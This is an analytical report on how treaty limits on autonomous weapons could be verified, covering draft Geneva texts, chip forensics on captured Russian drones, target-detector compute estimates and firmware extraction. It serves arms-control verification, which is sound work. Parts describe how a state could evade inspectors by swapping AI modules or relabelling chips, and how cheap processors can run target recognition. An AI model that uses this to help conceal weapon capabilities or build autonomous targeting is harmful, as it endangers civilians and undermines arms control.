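# Verifying treaty limits on AI weapons through firmware analysis, signal monitoring and open-source intelligence

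## What an inspector would have to establish

In arms control, verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping its treaty obligations. Computer scientists also use the word for proving that software behaves as intended. States have built verification systems for nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and conventional armies, but nobody has built one for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human decision on each attack. No treaty restricting these weapons is in force. Most methods for checking such a treaty are either proposals or techniques that security researchers and drone forensic examiners developed for other purposes.

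Consider an armed drone with a camera, a radio link, an onboard computer and a missile under each wing. As a remotely operated weapon, it sends video to a distant operator, who picks a target and sends the command to fire. With different software, the onboard computer compares the same video with stored patterns, selects a target and issues the same command over the same wire. An inspector walking around the drone would see no difference after the change. The central problem, according to the physicist Jürgen Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), is that the same machine can serve in both roles and only the control software differs.

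A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check. Bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings are visible from outside, and inspectors could confirm their absence on site, as they checked army equipment under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Altmann thinks such a ban would be the best outcome for verification but sees no prospect of it, because around 40 countries already own armed drones. Any realistic limit would therefore have to distinguish permitted weapons from forbidden ones by their software.

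The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside but had different warhead configurations. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a detector, without opening either one and with little disruption to the base. The neutron reading was a physical measurement that any trained expert could check against an objective standard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) find no equivalent for AI. They think research that tries to break neural networks down into parts humans can understand has not matured enough to yield evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

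Fujimoto and Benz's comparison is fair, but they hold AI verification to a higher standard than missile inspection. They want a method that detects harmful outcomes before they happen, while the INF inspectors only had to identify the missile in front of them. Drone inspectors could also settle for narrower facts, provided it is clear which facts the treaty requires.

### Four separate claims

*Firmware* is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. On a drone it reads the sensors, drives the motors, handles the radio and releases the weapon. A *model* is a trained neural network, stored on a memory chip as a large block of numbers that describe its layers and weights. Engineers set the weights beforehand by training the network on examples, usually on large computers on the ground. *Inference* is running the finished model on new data. For example, the processor takes a camera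 frame, runs it through the layers and outputs "vehicle, 93% confidence, upper left". An *AI chip* is a processor designed to do this arithmetic quickly. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) advises inspectors to concentrate on inference chips, because a drone in the field performs inference and seldom training.

Mittelsteadt divides the inspector's problem into whether a system contains AI and which functions that AI could command. For a treaty about attacks, it helps to divide the problem further, into four claims that need different evidence.

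1. **The hardware claim:** the device has a processor able to run AI.
2. **The model claim:** the device holds a model that can recognise targets.
3. **The trigger claim:** that model can fire the weapon without a human command.
4. **The order claim:** a human ordered a particular attack.

An inspector can test the hardware claim by opening the casing and identifying the chips, but the result is weak evidence either way. A drone may carry an AI chip purely for navigation. The absence of one does not rule out AI, since an ordinary processor may be enough to run it on a small drone, as Mittelsteadt concedes.

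To check the claim about the model, the inspector needs the contents of the memory. Even then, reading the weights reveals little because, as Mittelsteadt notes, machine learning produces software that skilled engineers often cannot decipher. To learn whether the model recognises tanks or runways, the inspector would probably have to run it on test images or find its list of labels.

The trigger claim concerns what the model is connected to. If the model's output is used only to draw a box around each vehicle on the operator's screen, the hardware and model claims are true but the trigger claim is false. Mittelsteadt argues that AI in a weapon is often harmless in itself, and that the problem is its ability to communicate with and control critical parts such as the firing mechanism. The inspector therefore has to trace every route by which a fire command can reach the weapon.

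An inspector should also trace software with no neural network in it, because finding no AI in a device doesn't show that a human must fire it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, has searched for, tracked and engaged targets without operator input since 1980.

The order claim is about a specific event, so nobody can settle it from the device's design. A drone with a working autonomous mode may have been under manual control during the attack. Proof that an operator ordered one strike also doesn't establish what the drone could have done at another time. Evidence for the claim has to come from the time of the attack: recordings from the control station, logs on the drone, or radio traffic between the two.

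### How the treaty's wording picks the claim

Which claim matters most depends on what the treaty forbids. The nearest thing to a treaty text is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement. The draft, *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises such a weapon as a system of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. The characterisation does not mention AI. Under it, the legal question is whether the trigger claim is true, and the hardware and model claims are only clues.

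The experts reinforced this at their closing session in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. If a drone's firmware contained an unused autonomous mode, a state could therefore not answer an inspector by saying it had built the drone for remote control.

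The recorded understanding does not settle the harder question of whether "capable" covers a drone that has no autonomous mode today but could run one after an upload. If the term covers that drone, it covers a large share of the armed drones in service. If it does not, a drone's legal status can change with each new version of its firmware.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that there is also no agreed account of what selecting a target involves, although most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on it. If an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain type and it finds one, the human and the machine may have selected the target together, or only the machine may have. Under the Geneva chair's distinction, personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they name only a category and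 the system works out which objects in it to attack, the weapon stays within the characterisation. An inspector would therefore have to know what kinds of instruction a drone accepts, as well as whether it can fire unaided.

Altmann proposes that the treaty instead require a responsible, accountable human to control every attack. The inspector would then mainly have to establish that a human ordered each attack, and would have little need to examine the drone's internals.

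The Geneva text has also moved somewhat away from restricting possession and toward restricting use. The December 2025 draft included a clause under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. On 3 September 2026 the chair withdrew a paragraph from the draft final report because delegations could not agree on how binding its language should be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that day's meeting, records Austria's regret at the loss of a paragraph that had covered manufacturing. If a future treaty restricts only use, an inspector who opens a drone in a warehouse cannot find a violation there, whatever the drone contains, and the inspection would provide little beyond early warning.

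The claim about the model would matter more under other treaty wording. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and for limiting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To check either rule, an inspector would have to establish what a drone's model recognises, including whether "person" is one of its categories. The December 2025 draft also calls on states to limit the area, duration and number of engagements of an operation. An inspector would check those limits through mission settings and logs, with little need to examine the model.

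### Three kinds of access

An inspector's methods depend on how close the inspector can get to the weapons. In arms control, the *prover* is the state trying to show that it complies, and the *verifier* is the state or body that checks whether it does.

| Access | Methods it allows | Claims it can bear on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection with consent | Identifying chips, reading agreed parts of the firmware, measuring emissions while the device runs, checking sealed records of attacks, watching manoeuvres | All four, as far as the prover permits |
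| Captured or wrecked device | Identifying chips, copying memory, analysing firmware, recovering logs, measuring emissions if the device still works | Hardware, model and trigger; order if the logs survive |
| Observation from a distance | Monitoring radio links, satellite images, videos of attacks, procurement records, company statements, witnesses | Mainly order, indirectly; public material may also bear on hardware and models |

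Inspecting with the prover's consent allows the widest choice of methods but gives inspectors the least independence, because the prover knows the date of the visit, prepares the device and decides which parts stay closed. Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to let anyone inspect a weapon's operating system, so his proposals rely on opening only the parts that control the use of force. Altmann would give the job to an international treaty organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and regards states inspecting one another as second best. Both accept that the prover could load new software as soon as the inspectors leave.

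An examiner can take apart a captured drone without the owner's permission, destroying components if necessary, and the owner has had no chance to prepare it for inspection. But the captor is usually the owner's enemy and has an interest in finding a violation, and the owner can claim that the captor altered the evidence. The crash may have destroyed the memory, or the owner may have encrypted it. One drone is also weak evidence about a whole fleet, especially if the fleet has since received newer firmware.

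An observer at a distance can see what weapons do but not their software. States already watch one another with their own satellites, sensors and signal interception, which arms controllers call *national technical means*. Outsiders can add *open-source intelligence*, which is evidence from public material such as video and procurement records. Altmann suggests two signs that should prompt questions: reactions on the battlefield too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Neither would prove a violation, because an alert crew might react quickly and a large swarm might have many operators. Altmann uses such signs to choose which attacks to investigate, which seems an appropriate use of them.

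### Secrecy and the use of hashes

More access would settle more claims, but states have good reasons to refuse it. Evidence that proves compliance may also expose a weapon's weaknesses (the *transparency-security tradeoff*). An inspector with a copy of a drone's recognition model could find out which paint schemes or decoys fool it, and one with the radio code could look for ways to jam the link. Altmann expects armed forces to regard any inspection of control software as much too intrusive. Mittelsteadt likewise warns that openness brings cyber risk. He assumes that looking at the circuit boards reveals less than reading the code, because a chip's design can't be made out with the naked eye, but he leaves it to engineers to confirm this. In September 2026 Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that nothing in the experts' final report requires states to share source code or training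 data.

A *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from data, partly solves the problem. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function called SHA-256 turns the King James Version of the Book of Genesis, which is 39,808 words long, into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text that produces the same string.

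These properties let the verifier keep the hash while the prover keeps the data. Later the prover hands over the data, or presents the device again, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the two hashes match, the data has not changed. An inspector could use this to check that a drone still carries the firmware it had at the last visit, or that a state has not edited its recording of an attack.

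A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed. It is not evidence that the firmware was compliant or that the original recording was honest. If the data are short and predictable, such as a single "yes" or "no", the verifier can work out what they are by hashing every possibility, so engineers usually add a secret random number before hashing.

### How good the verification has to be

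No method will catch every violation, so negotiators need a standard for what is good enough. The usual one comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. In Mittelsteadt's quotation of him, if the other side exceeds a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the violation should be detected early enough for an effective response that denies the violator its benefit.

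For drones, the part about significance makes the inspector's job easier, because a workshop that modifies three drones does not change the balance of a war, and missing it would not count as failure. The part about time makes the job harder. Breaking a missile treaty on a large scale meant building missiles, which takes years and leaves traces, while a country with thousands of remotely operated drones might only have to distribute a software update. Altmann's plan, under which states would hand over attack records after months or perhaps a year, would often be too slow by Nitze's standard, since a short war could be over by then. It fits better with a second, more modest goal that Mittelsteadt describes, which is to discourage cheating by making states unsure that they would escape discovery.

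The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, was more pessimistic. It judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable", while proposing work on technical means to verify future agreements. Altmann quotes this judgement and accepts much of it. He says it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously, but he thinks a treaty can do without that confirmation if it provides for checking the attacks themselves. The commission's judgement therefore looks strong against the trigger claim and weaker against the order claim. Altmann has not refuted it on the order claim either, because he says his scheme still needs development, simulation and a systematic study of how states might cheat it.

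### Where the law stands

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report, which lists elements for a possible instrument and leaves the nature of that instrument open. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November and, Jurist reported, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

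The December 2025 draft has no provision for verification. It creates no inspectorate, gives no state a right to examine another's weapons and requires no exchange of data about them. The closest it comes is that each state would review the legality of its own weapons and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. States could choose whether to share their experience of legal reviews. The July 2026 draft, as the ICRC describes it, called for the operation of these weapons to be traceable and explainable. That could produce useful records, but a requirement to keep records does not give outsiders a right to see them. The two provisions that the ICRC asked states to add concern targets, not verification.

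In den Bosch presented the adopted report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee later in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, he said the agreed elements cover the characterisation, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. He did not list verification. At the same meeting, Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. If states did so, an outside inspector trying to establish that a human order existed would have no common definition of such an order.

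## Identifying the processors and other components

The hardware claim is the only one of the four that investigators already test routinely. Ukraine's military intelligence service and Conflict Armament Research, a Britain-based organisation that traces weapons in war zones, take apart Russian weapons that have crashed or been shot down. By August 2026 the Ukrainian service had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). Much of this work supports sanctions enforcement, so the investigators mainly want to know who made and sold each part. A treaty inspector could use the same procedure, but would also need to know what each part was connected to.

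### Taking a drone apart

Once a bomb disposal team has made the warhead safe, and before anyone opens the casing, the examiner photographs the drone wreckage where it lies and notes the place, the time and the attack it came from. The examiner numbers each piece and lists everyone who has handled it, in case the drone's owner alleges tampering.

The examiner then opens the drone layer by layer, photographing each layer before unplugging anything, because once the boards are loose, nobody can tell from them alone which camera fed which computer. The examiner records every part and its position. For example, War & Sanctions' *Geran-3 UAV* (2025), an entry in the Ukrainian service's public database, places a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's single-board computer, on the tracker board of a jet-powered drone. The entry gives a photograph number, the marking, the manufacturer and its home country.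 For the newer jet-powered drones, Ukraine also records serial numbers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026).

Most chips carry a logo, a part number and a date code. The code is often four digits for the year and week, so 2541 would mean the 41st week of 2025. In a Shahed attack drone, Conflict Armament Research found a voltage converter whose marking showed it was made in the week of 9 to 15 January 2023. An inspector can use the part number to find the manufacturer's data sheet, which describes what the chip does.

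The examiner can use the data sheets to sort the parts into processors, memory, cameras, radios and antennas. A processor that runs neural networks is usually easy to spot, because it gets hot enough to need a metal heat sink and has memory chips close beside it. The memory chips may hold the firmware, so the examiner sets them aside for copying. For each camera, the examiner notes whether the cable goes only to a video transmitter or also to a computer. The examiner also checks what each antenna is for. The Observation Post, a newsletter, describes a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed-136, with an array of four antenna elements. Arrays of that type protect satellite navigation from jamming, so finding one doesn't show that anyone can send the drone commands.

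### Tracing parts to makers and sellers

To trace a part, the examiner sends its photograph and serial number to the manufacturer and asks who bought it, then asks that buyer the same question. Parts often pass through intermediaries. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026) describes an Austrian motion sensor, made in 2024, that went to a company in Hong Kong that July and was later found in a Russian drone at the front.

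*A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how journalists traced a modem from a Geran-5 and then posed as a Russian military supplier. The maker did not object to military use and invoiced them $2.87 million for 500 modems, or about $5,700 each. An international inspectorate could hardly use this kind of deception, but it could ask member states to make their companies answer questions about such sales.

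A chip's manufacturing date is more useful than its seller, which has little bearing on whether a weapon is autonomous. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports that a Geran-4 shot down in mid-August contained American and European parts only months old. If a treaty exempted weapons built before a certain date, a chip made after that date would show that someone had assembled or repaired the weapon since the cutoff.

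### False and missing markings

Tracing also exposes counterfeits. Militarnyi's *More Than Half of Identified Components in North Korean Missiles Counterfeit* (2026) reports that Conflict Armament Research examined debris from 11 North Korean missiles and sent 147 requests to manufacturers. Of the 81 components it traced, 42 were counterfeit or suspect. The share was about 20% for Russian weapons. Manufacturers recognised the fakes by wrong fonts, faulty logos and, in some cases, date codes from before the company existed.

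Those fakes were probably meant to cheat buyers by passing off a cheap chip as a good brand. A state hiding an AI chip would instead label a capable chip as an ordinary one. Something similar has already happened with a radio. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025) shows a module from a Russian Gerbera drone labelled as an HX-50, an industrial modem for fixed sites. Ukrainian military analysts identified it as an XK-F358, which has considerably more functions and can link drones into a network. The reporters traced the same model from the Geran-5.

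Some chips have no label. Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* reports that many of the parts in a captured Lancet, a drone that circles before diving on its target, were unmarked. A laboratory can X-ray such a chip, or dissolve its plastic package in acid and read the marks on the silicon. Acid destroys the chip, so that method suits captured drones but not ones a state still wants to fly. If the board works, the examiner can often query the chip through its debugging port, which returns a 32-bit code for the maker, part and version, unless the owner has disabled the port.

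### Chip inspection as a first pass

AI chips are recognisable because they are designed for the unusual kind of computing that neural networks need. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the products. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them in parallel. The processor of a Raspberry Pi 4 has four cores, while the graphics processor in a Jetson Orin NX, a small AI computer made by the American company Nvidia, has 1,024 simpler ones. Networks also tolerate rounding, so they can use 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The weights then take up a quarter of the memory, and the multiplying circuits can be much smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. Because the weights must move repeatedly from memory to those circuits, designers place the memory close by and make the connection wide.

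Mittelsteadt proposed in 2021 that inspectors look for AI chips. If the subsystem that releases the weapon contained no AI chip and had no connection to one, the inspectors could conclude that AI probably did not control it. He called the method blunt and recommended it as a "first pass" to choose which systems need closer examination.

The proposal relied on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Mittelsteadt, that 70% of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) within five years, a period that ended in February 2026. Because these ASICs would be used only for AI, Mittelsteadt inferred that inspectors would soon be able to identify most AI devices by their chips.

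### What investigators found in Ukraine

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use near Sumy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 containing a Jetson Orin. The intelligence service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, but UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* notes that an operator can also fly it manually over a Ukrainian mobile network. The parts list alone therefore cannot show which mode a given V2U was using when it attacked.

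The service has found similar modules in other weapons. A Shahed-136 of the MS series shot down near Sumy contained a Jetson Orin, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera*. The Klin, a small drone with a warhead of up to 5 kg, uses the older Jetson TX2 to acquire targets automatically, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* reports.

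In August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine identified a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new cruise missile. Its article *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) states that the module "may indicate" AI, a more cautious claim than the service made about the V2U drone. Since the V2U contains a module from the same family, the service's greater confidence about the drone presumably came from the drone's software or from watching it fly. A careful log of which weapon each part came from also matters, because published accounts can conflict. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* connects the Monochrome's module with a Chinese Honpho camera, but Defence Intelligence of Ukraine lists that camera as part of a Geran-4.

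The most detailed case concerns the Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026 one crashed beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that investigators concluded no human had chosen the exact target. Air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because wreckage in the city contained Nvidia modules and the drones had no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the storage was unencrypted and contained terrain images and code showing that the drone had learned to recognise targets such as propane tanks.

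Officials showed the reporters debris from two unexploded Molniyas. The reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. This independently confirms the hardware in those two drones but not in the drone that killed the three people, and the account of the software comes from the Ukrainian side. The fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the report was false but declined to rate it for lack of primary evidence, according to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. Still, the investigators worked much as Mittelsteadt recommended, using the chip as a reason to read the software.

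It is hard to say how common these modules are. Jackson reports that the Ukrainian database held 6,377 component records on 13 November 2026, and that nine of them, across seven types of weapon, named Nvidia as the manufacturer. Each record describes a kind of part, so it may represent one recovered drone or hundreds. There is also little outside checking. The 13 Ukraine dispatches that Conflict Armament Research published from 2022 to early 2024 cover missiles, warheads, engines and ordinary electronics, not AI modules.

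On this evidence the forecast was half right. Several of the weapons with automatic targeting contain a recognisable AI computer. A Jetson, though, is a graphics processor combined with ordinary processor cores, not an ASIC, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups for all kinds of work. Russia also has to buy what resellers will supply, so its choices may not be typical of other armies. Some Russian drones now navigate to a target without an AI chip.

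### How much computing a target detector needs

A state might try to prove compliance by arguing that its drone cannot be autonomous because the processor is too slow. Whether this argument works depends on how much computing power target recognition needs.

YOLO11n is a small object detector that the company Ultralytics publishes on the internet. It has 2.6 million weights and recognises 80 kinds of object, including people, trucks and boats. By the company's count it needs 6.5 billion operations for one picture of 640 by 640 pixels. At 30 frames per second:

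6.5 billion × 30 = 195 billion operations per second

Nvidia rates the 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX at 100 trillion operations per second, so the detector would need about 0.2% of its capacity. The module would be slower in practice, because the rating is a peak figure for networks in which half the weights are zero. But even at a tenth of the rated speed, it would have about 50 times the capacity the detector needs.

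An ordinary processor has no such rating, but its peak is easy to calculate. The Raspberry Pi 4 has four cores running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, and each core can do at most eight 32-bit operations per cycle, so the peak is 48 billion operations per second. The table uses the same method for other chips. Its first two rows use 8-bit numbers and the rest use 32-bit numbers.

| Processor | Peak speed (billion operations per second) | Maximum YOLO11n frame rate |
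| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Orin NX | 100,000 | about 15,000 per second |
| Rockchip RV1106, a security camera chip | 500 | 77 per second |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 154 | 24 per second |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 48 | 7 per second |
| STM32H7, a microcontroller used in drone flight controllers | about 1 | one every 7 seconds |

Real programs fall well short of these peaks. If the Raspberry Pi 4 reached a third of its peak, it would process about 2.5 frames per second. Shrinking the picture to 320 by 320 pixels cuts the work to a quarter and raises the rate to about 10 frames per second. A drone flying at 40 metres per second would then travel four metres between frames, which is good enough to hit a ship or a fuel tank, though perhaps not a moving car. The drone would also recognise its target later with the smaller picture. Engineers can partly get around these limits by running the detector only occasionally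 and using a simpler program to track the object in between.

A state could therefore offer this proof only for very simple drones. On a racing-style drone with analogue video, a microcontroller keeps the aircraft level while the picture goes straight from the camera to the transmitter. Nothing on board could run YOLO11n at a useful speed, and an inspector could confirm that by identifying every chip. A drone with digital video, however, needs a processor to compress the picture. Cheap camera chips such as the RV1106 now include a small AI accelerator, so a state could have an innocent reason for fitting a chip that is fast enough for target recognition.

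Even a convincing proof would cover only onboard image recognition. A model running on another drone or on the ground could send the fire command by radio, so Mittelsteadt also requires a subsystem to be cut off from external AI. Some weapons also find targets without recognising images. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reports that Russia has begun fitting the Geran-2 with a passive radar seeker, which lets the drone detect and attack air defence radars by their signals. Homing on a radio signal takes far less computation than finding a truck in an image.

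### Is a missing AI chip good evidence?

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that finding an AI chip in a weapon is inconclusive, but that the absence of one is strong evidence that the weapon lacks autonomous capabilities.

The evidence from Ukraine supports what Mittelsteadt says about finding a chip, but it supports the rest of his argument less well. According to Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia's newest jet drone*, a Raspberry Pi flies the final attack run of the jet-powered Geran-4 drones that have been hitting grain ships in Ukrainian ports. Mittelsteadt expected ordinary processors to be enough for small drones but thought that large, fast weapons might need AI chips. Searching for one brand would not help either, because several Chinese companies sell boards comparable to the Raspberry Pi 4, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze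 drone with Raspberry Pi 4*.

The Geran-4 is an imperfect counterexample, though, because it also has a radio link, according to Trench Art's *Russia's Best A.I. Drones Are Blasting Ukraine's Grain Ships*. An operator may therefore choose the ship and leave only the final approach to the computer. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* drew this distinction in 2025, judging that such drones still relied on humans because they could not distinguish targets independently. The Geran-4 does show that a Raspberry Pi can process images fast enough to steer an attack, and the calculation above suggests that a Raspberry Pi could run a small detector too.

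The more autonomous weapons there are without an AI chip, the weaker the evidence a missing chip provides that a weapon is remotely operated. Suppose nine in ten autonomous drones had an AI chip, and one in ten remotely operated drones did. A drone without a chip would then be nine times as likely to come from the remotely operated group as from an equally large autonomous group. If only half of the autonomous drones had a chip, it would be 1.8 times as likely. These proportions are invented, but the real share of autonomous drones with an AI chip is probably falling as detectors shrink and ordinary processors get faster. Kallenborn's rule would be safer if inspectors checked for any processor above a stated speed, not just for an AI chip.

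### Chips that change function and drones that change chips

Some processors have no fixed function. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic circuits, and a configuration file determines how they connect. The same chip can decode video or run a neural network, depending on the file. The captured Lancet contained a Xilinx Zynq, which combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores, and The Observation Post lists a Xilinx FPGA next to the Jetson in the Geran-2 found near Sumy. An inspector can determine from the part number how large a network the chip could hold, but needs the configuration file to learn what the chip does. Many FPGAs load that file from a separate memory chip at every start, so a state could replace it without altering the FPGA.

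Drones of the same type also differ from one another. Russia modifies the Geran within weeks in response to Ukrainian defences, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. The Geran-2 from June 2025 had a Jetson and an FPGA, while The Observation Post describes a reconnaissance version from February 2026 with a Raspberry Pi 5 and a small Windows computer. Other changes have more to do with supply. UNITED24 Media's *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* compares a Geran-2 built in 2026 with one recovered in Kyiv in February 2025 and finds Chinese substitutes for some of the simpler parts. An inspector would therefore have to open a sample of the drones to draw conclusions about the fleet.

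In an inspection by consent, the prover can create such differences on purpose. The Orin NX and the smaller Orin Nano plug into a socket much like the one for a laptop's memory, so a technician could remove the module before the inspectors arrive and put it back after they leave. The inspectors would still see the empty socket and could ask what it was for.

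## Extracting the firmware and tracing what can fire the weapon

An examiner has to read a drone's software to find out whether the drone holds a target-recognition model and whether that model can fire the weapon. Security researchers routinely do this with routers, cameras and consumer drones, usually to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. The early steps of a treaty inspection would be much the same.

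### Getting a copy of the firmware

The easiest way to get the firmware is from the owner, although the examiner then has to check that the drone runs the version the owner supplied. Some makers of consumer drones also publish update files, but armies do not, so the examiner usually has to read a captured weapon's firmware from its memory chip.

More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026), in *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, tried to extract the firmware from three cheap Holy Stone drones. They clipped a USB reader to the legs of each memory chip while it was still on the circuit board, so they didn't have to unsolder it. On two of the drones, the HS175D and the HS720, about three in four attempts succeeded with small hook clips and roughly half with alligator clips. Most failures came from poor electrical contact. They also connected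 to a debugging port on the HS175D's flight controller and could read its internal memory because the read protection was off.

The researchers calculated a SHA-256 hash of every copy. For the HS175D and the HS720, all successful copies of the same chip had the same hash, which is good evidence that the copies were accurate. For the HS360S, the reading software returned success codes and files of the right size, but the hashes differed between attempts, and the copy the researchers analysed was almost entirely blank. An inspector who relied on the success code might have reported that the drone contained no AI, so an examiner should copy a chip more than once and compare the hashes.

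Once two copies match, the examiner stores one untouched and works on duplicates. In an inspection by consent, the owner and the inspector can both sign a record of the hash when the copy is made, so that neither can later substitute a different file. A captor doesn't have the owner there as a witness, and so cannot use a hash to disprove a claim that the memory was changed before it was copied.

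### Separating blank, compressed and encrypted data

A raw copy is one long run of bytes with no list of files. To find out which parts are worth opening, examiners measure the *entropy* of each block, which is how evenly the possible byte values are spread. A byte can have 256 values. If pᵢ is the share of bytes in the block that have the value i, the entropy in bits per byte is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

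Take a block of eight bytes, A A A A B B C D. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so:

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

Eight identical bytes would score 0. A long block in which all 256 values were equally common would score 8, the maximum.

Blank memory therefore scores close to 0 and program code somewhere in the middle. Compression removes repetition and encryption makes data look random, so both push the score towards 8. More and colleagues slid a 4,096-byte window along each copy, treating scores above 7 as high and scores below 1 as low.

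| Drone | Average entropy | Windows above 7 | Windows below 1 | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HS175D | 6.58 | 81.3% | 16.4% | A compressed Linux system |
| HS720 | 1.58 | 0.1% | 47.9% | A small Linux system with large blank areas |
| HS360S | 0.19 | 0% | 90.5% | Nothing recognisable |

Entropy alone does not distinguish compression from encryption. Compressed data usually begin with a known signature, and a standard program can unpack them. If a block has entropy close to 8 bits per byte, has no signature and cannot be unpacked by any of the programs tried, it is probably encrypted.

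Neural network weights can also have high entropy. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero. If engineers store them as 8-bit numbers and the curve has a standard deviation of 32 steps, the entropy is about 7 bits per byte. A block of several megabytes that stays near that level, slightly below the entropy of compressed data, is worth examining.

### Identifying the programs and finding a model

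More and colleagues searched a copy of the HS175D drone's firmware with Binwalk, a program that recognizes known file types by their signatures. They found the program that starts the drone, a Linux kernel and a compressed file system with about a thousand files and folders. They then ran EMBA, an automated analysis tool, for about seven hours. It identified an ARM processor, the Linux version, a video encoder and the software that runs the drone's Wi-Fi network. Their published component list includes no neural-network library.

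An examiner looking for AI would search the unpacked files for traces of the libraries that run neural networks. Most developers use a library such as TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime or Nvidia's TensorRT instead of writing their own code, and these libraries leave recognisable function names and version numbers in the firmware. Model files have signatures too. A TensorFlow Lite file, for instance, has "TFL3" near the start. A text file that lists "person", "car" and "truck" is another good lead.

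A small memory chip can still hold an AI model. At one byte per weight, the YOLO11n detector would take up less than a third of the HS720's 8-megabyte chip.

If the model is a separate file in a common format, the examiner can open it in a free viewer and see its layers, input image size and number of output categories. If the categories are numbered but not named, the examiner has to run test images to find out what each number means.

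### Recovering a model from compiled code

Some compilers translate a whole network into ordinary machine code, which leaves no model file to find. *DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that recovers the model from such code. Most of a network consists of nested loops that multiply and add. The program finds these loops and works out the formula each one calculates, using symbols in place of actual numbers. It only has to follow one pass through each loop, because every pass does the same calculation on different data.

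DnD then compares the formula with a library of known operations. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, and a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, are both sums of products. DnD tells them apart by counting loops, since a convolution needs at least four and a fully connected layer needs two.

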